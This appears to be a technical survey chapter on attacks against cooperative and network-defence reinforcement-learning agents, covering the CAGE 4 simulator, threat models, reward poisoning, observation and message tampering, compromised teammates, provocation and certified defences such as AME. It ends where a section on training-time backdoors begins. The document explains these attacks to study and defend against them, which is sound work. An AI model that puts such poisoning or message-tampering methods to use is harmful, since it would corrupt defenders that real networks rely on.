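# Attacks on cooperative and network-defence reinforcement-learning agents: partial observability, communication channels and defences

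## How cooperative agents and network-defence agents work, and where an attacker can reach them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding the outcomes. Through trial and error, the agent learns a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns its observations into actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn or act together, and in a cooperative team they all share one reward. Since about 2021, public competitions have also encouraged researchers to train agents that defend computer networks, alone or in teams, by deciding how to respond when an intruder may have broken in.

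A change to a neural network's input that is too slight for a person to notice can produce a very different output. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, describes how researchers extended this finding from image classifiers to agents that act over time. Unlike a classifier, these agents can also be attacked through the messages they rely on from one another, or by an opponent who provokes them into acting. For network defence, the risk is still mostly in the future. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

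### A small network as an example

In a small example, an office network has two workstations and one server. At any moment each machine is either clean or under an intruder's control, which gives eight possible states. The defending agent sees only an observation of the state, here one alarm bit per machine, and the alarms are sometimes wrong. At each step it can wait, isolate one machine from the rest of the network, or restore one machine from a clean copy, which gives it seven possible actions.

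The environment then returns a reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives example values for a task of this kind: −2 when an intruder compromises a machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening. The example here applies the −2 at every step the intruder stays, and adds a penalty of 0.5 for every step a machine is isolated, since its user cannot work.

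The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Agents in the Q-learning family estimate a Q-value for every action and normally take the action with the highest one.

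Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder holds the server 10% of the time. The alarm rings on 80% of steps when the intruder is there and on 10% of steps when the server is clean. A single alarm then raises the probability of an intruder to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, waiting is worth 0.1 − 2 × 0.47 = −0.84 and restoring is worth −1, if it clears the machine at once, so the agent waits. A second alarm in a row raises the probability to 88%, which lowers the value of waiting to −1.65, so the agent restores. The two options are worth the same when the probability of an intruder is 55%.

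Isolation is never the best action on this one-step view, because the intruder still holds the machine and the defender also incurs the isolation penalty. The benefit comes in later steps, because isolation keeps an intruder on a workstation from reaching the server, so Q-values have to include future rewards.

### Partial views, memory and messages

An alarm led to waiting in one case and restoring in the other, and only the preceding step differed. A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish the two cases. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that such "reactive" policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history of observations and actions. In practice, many agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal summary of the past from one step to the next. Wu, Wang and colleagues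 (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the theoretical counterpart, a belief state, which is a running estimate of how likely each true state is. The 47% and 88% above are beliefs in this sense.

Now divide the network between two defenders, one watching the workstations and the other the server. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's definition it consists of:

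- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the new state;
- a single reward function R(s, **a**) for the whole team;
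- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

Each agent i follows a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability that it takes action aᵢ after its own history hᵢ. The joint policy is the set of these local policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) consider the model applicable to decentralised network defence when the defenders' objectives align perfectly.

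Acting on histories makes the problem very large. A defender that has three actions and guards one machine would have 3² = 9 deterministic policies if it could see whether the machine was clean. If it sees only an alarm bit and must act on the history over ten steps, Amato's way of counting gives 3 to the power 1,024, a number with 489 digits. Adding a second such defender squares that number. In the worst case, solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time. Learned policies are therefore approximations that nobody has checked on every history, and an attacker can search for the histories on which they do badly.

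Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and the environment is partially observable. In the example, the server's defender waits after one alarm because its belief is 47%. If the other defender reports an intruder on a workstation, and that report raises the starting probability for the server from 10% to 40%, the same alarm yields a belief of 84% and the server's defender restores the server.

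### Shared observations and learned messages

The simplest way for agents to communicate is to pass on raw observations. The server's defender would receive the two workstation alarms as extra inputs, and a human auditor could read them as easily as the agent. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) describes this approach as common, but says it may be impractical when bandwidth, size, weight and power are limited. Alternatively, the agents can learn what to send.

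Foerster and colleagues proposed Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL). At every step, the agent chooses an action and a message, which comes from a small fixed vocabulary and reaches its teammates at the next step. The network estimates separate Q-values for actions and messages, so with the example's seven actions and a vocabulary of 256 messages it needs 263 outputs. A network that scored every action-message pair would need 1,792. The messages have no meaning in advance. A sender gains from a useful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it, so the two have to develop a convention together. Random exploration rarely finds one.

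CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, uses continuous vectors in place of symbols. Each agent j turns its view into a hidden vector hⱼ. In each round of communication it receives the average of its teammates' vectors,

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) × (sum of the hidden vectors of the other J − 1 agents),

and computes a new hidden vector from hⱼ and cⱼ. The team may repeat this for several rounds within a single time step before anyone acts. Because every operation is smooth, training can adjust the messages directly by tracing errors back through the channel.

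An attacker can shift a CommNet message by an arbitrarily small amount in any direction, but can only change a RIAL message by replacing it with another symbol. An attacker with access to the CommNet network can also use the gradients that help training to find the direction that does the most damage. CommNet averages incoming messages, which dilutes a single altered vector, though not by much in a small team. With five agents, each teammate supplies a quarter of what the receiver gets.

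### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative teams learn through centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use information that no agent will have during execution. One common design adds a critic, a second network that estimates Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) from the true state and all agents' actions, and uses the estimate to improve each agent's policy. Other methods learn the team's Q-value as a combination of individual Q-values, so that each agent can later act on its own.

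The developers discard the critic when training ends. In the example, the critic's input during training included whether the intruder actually held the server. The deployed defender has only alarms, messages and its own memory, and this arrangement gives it no independent way to check any of them.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by making mistakes, so researchers train them in simulators rather than on networks people depend on. One open-source simulator, CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), underlies the CAGE challenges, a public series run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In these challenges, blue agents defend the network, red agents attack it, and green agents represent ordinary users. The first two challenges called for a single defender and the third and fourth for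 a team, according to *CybORG++* (2024). Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025), who organised the fourth challenge, write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they used a team because single defenders scale poorly to large enterprise networks.

An intrusion in these simulations proceeds in stages. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages in CAGE 2: red discovers machines, discovers the services running on them, exploits a weakness, escalates to root access (full administrative control), and disrupts the machine's work with an action named Impact. Blue's Remove action works only before red has root, while Restore also works afterwards but incurs a penalty.

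TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* is set at a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. The scenario has four networks. Two are deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. The third is a headquarters network with public access, administration and office zones, and the fourth belongs to a contractor. Five blue agents defend the first three, with one agent for each zone of the deployed networks and one for the whole headquarters. The contractor network has no defender. The red attacker starts there, and blue can never evict it entirely. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the numbers change from episode to episode.

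Green agents work on their own machines or connect to services elsewhere. Occasionally one opens a phishing email, which gives red access. Green activity also sets off a false alert about 1% of the time. Red's fast scan of a machine takes one step and raises an alert 75% of the time; its quieter scan takes three steps and raises an alert 25% of the time. Blue can inspect a machine (two steps), set up a decoy service that no legitimate user uses (two steps), remove malicious processes (three steps), restore a machine (five steps), or block and allow traffic between zones (one step). An agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun.

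Each episode has three phases. In phase 1 every zone has the same low priority. In phase 2A the mission in deployed network A takes precedence, and the rules require that network's operational zone to disconnect from everything else. The same applies to network B in phase 2B. Blue starts at zero and can only lose points. The table gives the penalties for three kinds of event, in this order: a user's local work fails; a user cannot reach a service; red carries out an Impact or a user connects to a compromised service.

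| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

A defender's official score is its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each. The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published tables. Rice and colleagues found this to be one of several ways a score can mislead. The red agent used for scoring does not learn from the defender's behaviour. It chooses each move with fixed probabilities that depend on how far it has got with a machine. For example, once it has root access and nothing left to discover, it is equally likely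 to choose Impact or degrade the users' services.

Defenders may send one another 8-bit messages, and the rules let designers decide what the bits mean. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) proposed a scheme in which five bits mark the defenders' networks that malicious activity seems to come from, two bits give the level of compromise in the sender's own network (none, scanning or attempted exploits, user-level access, administrator access), and the last bit shows whether the sender is busy. Four of the five defenders observe 92 numbers per step, and 32 of those are message bits from teammates, so more than a third of their input can come over the channel. KEEP, one of the best submissions to the challenge, did not use the channel.

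### Five points of entry

The 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues sorts attacks on trained agents by what the attacker manipulates. The attacker may alter observations, alter messages in transit, send new malicious messages, alter an action after the agent has chosen it, or act in the environment in ways that cause the agent to make mistakes. Wu and colleagues also cover attacks during training. The chapters that follow group the work under five points of entry: training data, observations, messages, a teammate, and the opponent's own behaviour. The small network shows where each comes from.

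The first opening for an attacker is training, when a poisoning attack can corrupt the agent's experience. Suppose the attacker changes the reward records so that restoring a machine appears to carry a penalty of 3 points instead of 1. Looking one step ahead, restoring then always seems worse than waiting, whose penalty never exceeds 1.9. The agent learns to leave intruders alone, and still does so later, even on a network where every alarm works.

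Partial observability lets an attacker mislead an agent by tampering with its observations, because an agent that must tolerate noise will also tolerate some tampering that resembles it. After two alarms in a row, the server's defender puts the probability of an intruder at 88% and restores the server. If the attacker suppresses the second alarm, the probability falls to 16% and the defender waits. The defender has little reason to suspect tampering, since the alarm misses a real intruder one step in five anyway.

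Communication gives an attacker two more targets, the messages and the teammate. Suppose a report from the workstations' defender should have raised the starting probability that the server is compromised to 40%, but the attacker replaces it with an all-clear that lowers the probability to 2%. A genuine alarm on the server then raises it to only 14%, instead of 84%. To intercept and rewrite a message this way, the attacker needs a position on the link between the agents. Sending an additional false message may be easier, but a receiver that checks where messages come from is more likely to reject it. Standen and colleagues also observe that people may be unable to read learned messages. If so, the usual requirement that an alteration be too small for people to notice may not apply.

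A compromised teammate can pass a check on where messages come from, because it is a legitimate member of the team. It can also take harmful actions, such as restoring healthy machines. The Dec-POMDP cannot represent such a teammate, because it gives every agent the same reward. The next chapter covers formal attacker models that address this limitation.

Autonomous response adds the last point of entry, because an attacker can provoke the defender through activity it will notice on the network, without touching its sensors or communication channel. An intruder who triggers two alarms on a clean server raises the defender's belief that the server is compromised to 88%, and the defender takes a healthy server out of service. If the intruder repeats this, the defender's own responses do the damage. This could help an attacker in CAGE 4, where red's noisy scan takes one step, a Restore occupies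 a defender for five, and the defenders lose ten points for every failed piece of user work in the operational zone during a mission. Whether a particular trained defender falls for such provocation depends on its policy. An adversarial policy is one trained to find and exploit such weaknesses in a particular victim through ordinary actions in the shared environment.

### What the attacker knows, sees and can change

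A result about an attack means little without its threat model, the statement of what the attacker could do. Three limits define it.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim's design. A white-box attacker has the victim's internal parameters and can calculate which change to an input would most alter the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may observe the victim's behaviour, or train a surrogate model, work out an attack on it and hope that the attack also works on the victim. Some attacks use no information about the victim and amount to well-placed noise.

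Attackers differ in how much they can see of the situation at the moment of attack. A real intruder on the example network would know which machines it controls, but perhaps not which alarms have gone off or what the defenders have told each other. Many studies assume the attacker can see more than this. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read the global state, which none of the victims can do.

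Studies usually set a budget for what the attacker can change. One paper lets the attacker alter the observations of a fixed number of compromised agents, each within a small numerical bound. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen and colleagues, lets the attacker alter a set number of the messages reaching a single victim, and treats larger changes and a higher share of attacked time steps as adding to the risk of detection. Other work alters messages broadcast to the whole team. The first paper and *Finding the Weakest Link* both use the term white-box, but the first defines it as access to the global state and the victims' algorithms, while *Finding the Weakest Link* defines it as full knowledge of the victim system. Because the label alone is a poor guide to an attacker's strength, it is better to compare the limits on the attacker one by one.

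Bounds on the size of a perturbation also suit some targets better than others. A small error in a distance reading is physically plausible, but the alarms in CAGE 4 are zeros and ones, so a value of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any possible event on the network. For those inputs, the natural limit is on how many bits the attacker can flip and how often.

Finally, studies differ in the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any change of behaviour, force one specific action, bring about a particular state of the environment or lower the team's reward. In reinforcement learning, merely changing an agent's behaviour can achieve almost nothing, because the agent often has several good options. For example, an attack that makes the server's defender restore the machine one step later than planned changes the defender's action but lowers the team's reward by only about two points.

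## Mathematical results on worst-case attackers and guaranteed defences

A theorem can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas experiments measure only the damage from attacks that somebody tried. Some of those assumptions would be hard to satisfy on a real network, so the conditions below matter as much as the results.

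### False observations in an unchanged world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which models an attacker who tampers only with what an agent sees. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single agent sees the whole state s. Here the attacker shows it a false state ŝ, chosen from a permitted set B(s), such as the states within a small sensor error of s. The agent picks its action from π(a | ŝ), but the environment continues from the true state s.

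For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst permitted perturbation satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The minimum represents the attacker's choice, and the rest is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Anyone who knows the environment can start from a guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values converge. The analysis assumes that the attacker chooses based only on the current state, using a rule that doesn't change over time.

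Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states in a circle and a discount factor of 0.99. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
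| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The policy that is perfect without an attacker earns zero reward when attacked, because the attacker can always show it a false state that makes it choose the wrong action. The coin-flip policy ignores the observation, so it earns 50 with or without an attacker.

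In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic memoryless policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Here, no deterministic memoryless policy matches the coin flip from all three states, and no memoryless policy, random or not, is best from every state. The agent can earn 100 from state 2 only if it stays whatever it sees, but then it never leaves state 1 if it starts there, where the coin flip would have earned 50, so a designer has to decide which states matter more.

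Memory can remove some of the difficulty. Suppose the agent in the example could see and remember its rewards. It could then ignore the false observations and begin by staying once. If that earns 1, it must be in state 2 or 3, so it keeps staying and collects 100 in total. If it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves on, then stays, and collects 99. A deployed agent may not see its rewards, but past observations and actions can also help it work out where it is.

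Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that once the attacker's method is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, so its best policy typically depends on history. In a small grid world, their attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell, and it repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. The agent's policy was an exact lookup table that was optimal without an attacker, so neural-network errors can't explain the weakness. A history-dependent policy computed for that attacker was robust to it, though a new attacker could then adapt to that policy.

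The 2020 paper also limits how much an attacker can take away. If no permitted perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities by more than D (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), the loss from any state is at most αD, where

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (the largest absolute reward).

The coin-flip policy has D = 0 and loses nothing, but for most policies the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the total return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. In practice, it motivated a training penalty on such changes. This penalty is an empirical defence, with no useful guarantee at this discount factor.

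### A fixed policy as part of the environment

It is difficult to find the best policy against every attacker, and sometimes no such policy exists. Finding the best attack on a given policy is a more familiar kind of problem, as Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove for two competing teams in *SUB-PLAY*. They use this result as a step towards an attack that works when the attacker sees only part of the state.

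The probability of any complete course of events is a product of several factors: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each new state given both teams' actions, the chance of each thing the attacker observes, the chance of each action by the victim and the chance of each action by the attacker. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can change only the last of these. Everything else is as constant as the rules of the environment, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. In a single step, this amounts to averaging over the victim's possible actions b:

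P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_victim(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The attacker then has to maximise its own reward in an environment that doesn't change, which is what reinforcement-learning algorithms already do. The same argument applies to a victim with memory if the state includes the contents of that memory. An intruder in the small office network can learn that the defender restores the server after two alarms in a row, just as it can learn the alarm's error rate.

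Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper contains a version for false observations. The attacker's action is to choose a false state, its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and a large penalty keeps its choices within the permitted set. The attacker must be able to run the victim but needs no access to its parameters or gradients. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used this method to train attackers against two simulated walking robots. The earlier attack had reduced the robots' reward to less than a tenth of its normal level. The learned attack made them move in the opposite direction and receive a large negative reward.

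The attacker's problem can still be hard despite the equivalence. Partial observability also limits an attacker who sees only part of the state, and a team of attackers faces the same rapid growth in possible policies as a team of defenders. The theorem also doesn't cover how many trials the attacker needs, which could matter a lot on a monitored network.

The result is still a concern for policies that stay fixed after release. Ma and colleagues point out that a deployed system's parameters can stay fixed for months or years between updates. During that time an attacker can practise on one copy, and the resulting attack threatens everyone who uses the same product. Updating the policy breaks the assumption behind the proof because it changes the attacker's environment, but the old attack may still work.

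### Steering a team that is still learning

A team that keeps learning changes its policies using feedback that an attacker may be able to alter. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker positioned between the agents and their environment. It sees all states, actions and rewards, and can replace an action before it reaches the environment or a reward before it reaches the agent. The attacker tries to make the agents learn a target policy of its choosing.

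Liu and Lai call an attack successful if the number of times the agents depart from the target policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that departures become rare. For the attack to be efficient, the total amount of tampering must also grow more slowly than the number of steps. Because agents under a successful attack follow the target policy nearly all the time, an efficient attacker must mostly avoid tampering when they do.

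Mathematical proofs show that for some games and targets, no attack that alters only actions can be both successful and efficient. The same is true of attacks that alter only rewards, if the altered average rewards must stay within the normal range of 0 to 1. Without that limit, the attacker could assign huge negative rewards to every action it doesn't want the agents to take, which would be easy to detect.

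A small invented game shows why. Both actions pay 0.1, but the target action leads to a rich state one time in ten, while the alternative leads there nine times in ten. The game then ends, paying 1 in the rich state or 0.1 in the poor one. The attacker does nothing when the learner chooses the target action, and otherwise makes the alternative look as bad as it can.

| What the attacker alters | Apparent value of the target action | Lowest apparent value of the alternative |
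|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Rewards only | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Actions only | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Altering only the reward leaves the alternative action with better odds of reaching the rich state. The attacker could cut the final reward there, but the learner reaches that state in a tenth of all games even when it chooses the target action, so the attacker would have to keep tampering indefinitely. Altering only the action removes the better odds but makes the two choices equal, so the learner has no reason to prefer the target. An attacker who can alter both secretly substitutes the target action and reports a reward of zero whenever the learner chooses the alternative, so the alternative always looks worse.

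Liu and Lai prove that this mixed attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the environment or the learning algorithm. The proof assumes that the attacker knows its target policy, that this policy always gives every agent a positive reward, and that the learners have sublinear regret, meaning that their average shortfall per step against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. With m agents, a regret bound ℛ(T) over T steps and a smallest target reward R_min, the expected number of departures from the target policy is at most mℛ(T)/R_min, and the expected tampering is at most twice that. For five agents, a million steps, a regret bound of 1,000 and a smallest reward of 0.1, the expected departures are at most 1% of the agents' actions. Agents that learn well are therefore easier to steer, because they respond faster to false feedback.

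An attacker can sometimes succeed by altering only actions or only rewards. Altering actions can work if, at every state and step, some joint action is worse than the target policy for every agent. Altering rewards can work if the target action's reward exceeds the gap between the game's highest and lowest rewards multiplied by the number of steps remaining, which is a severe requirement in long games. An attacker who knows what outcomes it wants but not which policy produces them can first spend some episodes exploring. Against the V-learning algorithm, the amount of tampering and the attacker's losses over K episodes then grow as K to the power ⅔.

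The impossibility results assume that the attacker's tampering depends only on the current step and state. In the invented game, an attacker who remembered earlier choices could cut the final reward only when the learner had chosen the alternative, and altering rewards alone would then succeed with little tampering. The positive results require an attacker who can override every agent's actions during training, and learners with proven regret bounds, which deep neural networks generally lack.

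### Teammates who may be compromised

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extends the Dec-POMDP to cover hostile teammates by giving each agent a type, 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is compromised. Types are set at the start of an episode and don't change during it. An action from the attacker's policy replaces the one a compromised agent chose, and the team's reward depends on the actions actually taken. The other agents don't know anyone's type. In the main analysis, only one agent is compromised at a time.

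The agents can prepare for this in two ways. An *ex ante* solution weighs the possible types θ by their prior probabilities p(θ) throughout, and maximises

Σ_θ p(θ) × (the value under the worst attacker of type θ).

An *ex interim* solution replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability of each type given the history H the agent has observed. The agent can therefore cooperate closely with teammates that have behaved well and guard against those that haven't.

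Suppose, as an invented example, that a teammate has a 10% chance of being compromised. A healthy defender restores a machine without cause on 2% of steps, and a compromised one does so on 50%. After one needless restore, the probability that the teammate is compromised rises to 74%, and after two in a row it rises to 99%. An *ex ante* solution would still use the original probabilities of 10% for compromised and 90% for healthy.

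Both kinds of equilibrium exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the set of types is compact (as any finite set is) and the policies don't change over time. The equilibrium policies may need to choose actions at random, as in the coin-flip example. Li and colleagues also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst attacker. The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging to the true types, so every type must have a prior probability above zero and the agents must update by Bayes' rule.

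Real intrusions have finite length, and a CAGE 4 episode has 500 steps. A compromised agent that behaves normally gives its teammates no evidence, so it could wait and then do its damage before they update their beliefs. Bayes' rule also requires the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't have. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. They prove that their training algorithm converges under certain technical assumptions, but say that convergence from a finite amount of data without restrictive assumptions is an open problem.

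They tested the method in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft II battle, attacking each agent in turn. Against attackers trained to do the most damage, it stayed close to the highest achievable reward and performed about as well as agents that knew the true types. Averaged over a wider set of attacks, including random teammates and noisy observations, it beat the other methods by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in food gathering and 25.5% in StarCraft. These results support the approach, but they only measure performance against particular attackers and don't guarantee it against others.

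### A certificate for altered messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, offer a certificate for teams that exchange messages. Their defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), protects an agent that receives n messages at each step when an attacker can rewrite up to c of them arbitrarily and the agent doesn't know which. The attacker must control fewer than half of the messages, and the honest ones should overlap enough to suggest similar actions.

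The method has three steps:

1. During training, without an attacker, the agent sees its own history and a random subset of k messages at each step. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it.
2. In deployment, the agent runs the trained network on every possible subset of k messages, which yields one proposed action per subset.
3. If the actions are discrete, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a speed or a direction, it takes the median of each component.

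The certificate comes from counting subsets. Call a subset clean if the attacker altered none of its messages. There are (n choose k) subsets in all, of which (n − c choose k) are clean. The median version requires clean subsets to be in the majority:

(n − c choose k) > ½ (n choose k).

The voting version requires the winning action to have more votes than the number of contaminated subsets, which is (n choose k) − (n − c choose k). The table shows both conditions calculated for nine incoming messages, two of them corrupted.

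| Subset size k | All subsets | Clean subsets | Half of all subsets | Clean majority? | Votes needed to certify the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 18 | Yes | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42 | No | 50 |

Sun and colleagues likewise find that in a team of ten, where each agent receives nine messages, the largest valid subset contains two messages. A larger subset gives the agent more information but is more likely to include a corrupted message.

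When voting uses subsets of two, the attacker can influence at most 15 votes. An action with 16 votes must have at least one from a clean subset, so the trained policy would have chosen it on some set of genuine messages. If this holds at every step, the whole episode could also have happened without an attacker, given a particular draw of subsets. The return therefore cannot fall below the trained policy's lowest return in a clean environment. This formal reward guarantee requires both counting conditions to hold at every step.

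That floor may be low because it is the worst clean outcome, not the average. One clean vote is enough to certify an action, so if the honest subsets disagree, the attacker can add its 15 votes to the worst action any of them proposed. The agent can check the voting condition at each step, but the check doesn't provide an alternative action when the condition fails.

If three of five numbers are honest, the median of all five lies between the lowest and highest honest values, whatever the other two are. Similarly, each component of AME's action stays within the range that the clean subsets propose. If they propose driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, a speed in between is probably safe, but if some propose steering left around an obstacle and others right, a value in between could lead straight into it.

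The median version therefore has a weaker reward guarantee. Let ε_R be the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the clean range, and ε_P the largest difference in where they lead, added up over all possible next states. The worst-case loss, compared with the trained policy's clean value, is at most

(ε_R + γV_maxε_P) / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible absolute value of any policy. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100 and both differences at 0.01, the bound is 100, so it permits the loss of everything. The guarantee is useful only when the honest proposals are nearly interchangeable or the task is short.

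Running the network on all subsets takes little compute for small teams, with 36 runs per step in the example. For larger teams, Sun and colleagues allow a random sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. A single subset of two messages has a 21 in 36 chance (58%) of being clean, and with five subsets the chance of a clean majority is 66%. These probabilities apply to one step, and the chance of getting through a long episode without a failure is much lower.

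### How AME performed

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two main environments, using a subset size of two in both. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell one another where they have seen it. In InventoryManager, ten distributors share the demand they observe and adjust their stock. Each FoodCollector agent receives eight messages, so if two are corrupted, 15 of the 28 possible subsets are clean, which is only just a majority.

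The attacks included random messages, rearranged demand figures and messages from an adaptive attacker, which used reinforcement learning to find those that most reduced one victim's reward. With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack, as the theory predicts. With three corrupted messages, which is beyond the certified limit, AME still did better than an undefended team and a team that had trained against learned attackers. Those two teams sometimes did worse under attack than agents that didn't communicate. Each result is an average over five training runs.

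In a third test, nine agents jointly classified handwritten digits, each seeing a small patch of the image and sending messages it had learned to compose. AME's accuracy stayed high even when six messages were random noise. Random noise is a much weaker threat than six coordinated false messages, against which no majority method could offer a guarantee.

In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the agents' actions don't affect one another, so a misled victim harms only itself. Agents in a network-defence team are more interdependent, since one defender may block traffic that another needs.

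### Where the certificate stops

If the attacker corrupts half of the messages or more, AME guarantees nothing, and this limit is restrictive for small teams. In the two-defender example, each agent receives one message, so the certificate covers no corruption. A CAGE 4 defender receives four messages and could tolerate one corrupted message, but only with subsets of size one. With subsets of size two, only three of the six contain no corrupted message, which is not a majority. With subsets of size one, however, no vote could draw on reports from two teammates.

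Voting can also override an honest minority. Suppose only one of nine teammates has seen the intruder. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 subsets of two, and the other 28 subsets can outvote those 8. FoodCollector and InventoryManager suit AME better, because several agents may see the same food and all distributors draw on the same underlying demand. Defenders who watch different parts of a network have less overlap in what they see, so a true warning may look the same as a false one.

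The guarantee is also relative to how well the agent performs with only k messages. If a team needs all its messages to coordinate and performs poorly with two, AME certifies only that an attacker can't push performance much below that level. AME also assumes that everything else the agent uses, including its own observations and the training process, is free of tampering, so it gives no protection against false alarms or poisoning.

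Counting corrupted messages can be difficult too. In CommNet, one altered vector can affect every teammate's message in the following round, so an attacker who corrupts only one link can push c above the limit the certificate allows. Sun and colleagues suggest filtering out suspicious messages first, though the filter itself has no guarantee. In a team of 30 with three corrupted messages, correctly removing one would raise the largest valid subset size from five to eight.

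*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises earlier work for assuming that an attacker can reach only a limited number of message channels, and proposes a different defence with guaranteed lower bounds. Dropping that assumption requires some other limit on the attacker. If an attacker could replace every message arbitrarily, the messages would carry no reliable information, and the best guarantee would be what the agent can achieve on its own.

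## Experiments that corrupt an agent's training

The poisoning theorems in the previous chapter generally don't cover deep neural networks, so only experiments can show how corrupted training affects them. The main experiments on network defence come from a group at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Other researchers have planted backdoors in teams of cooperating agents, mostly in video games. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent meets a particular trigger.

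### The first poisoned network defender

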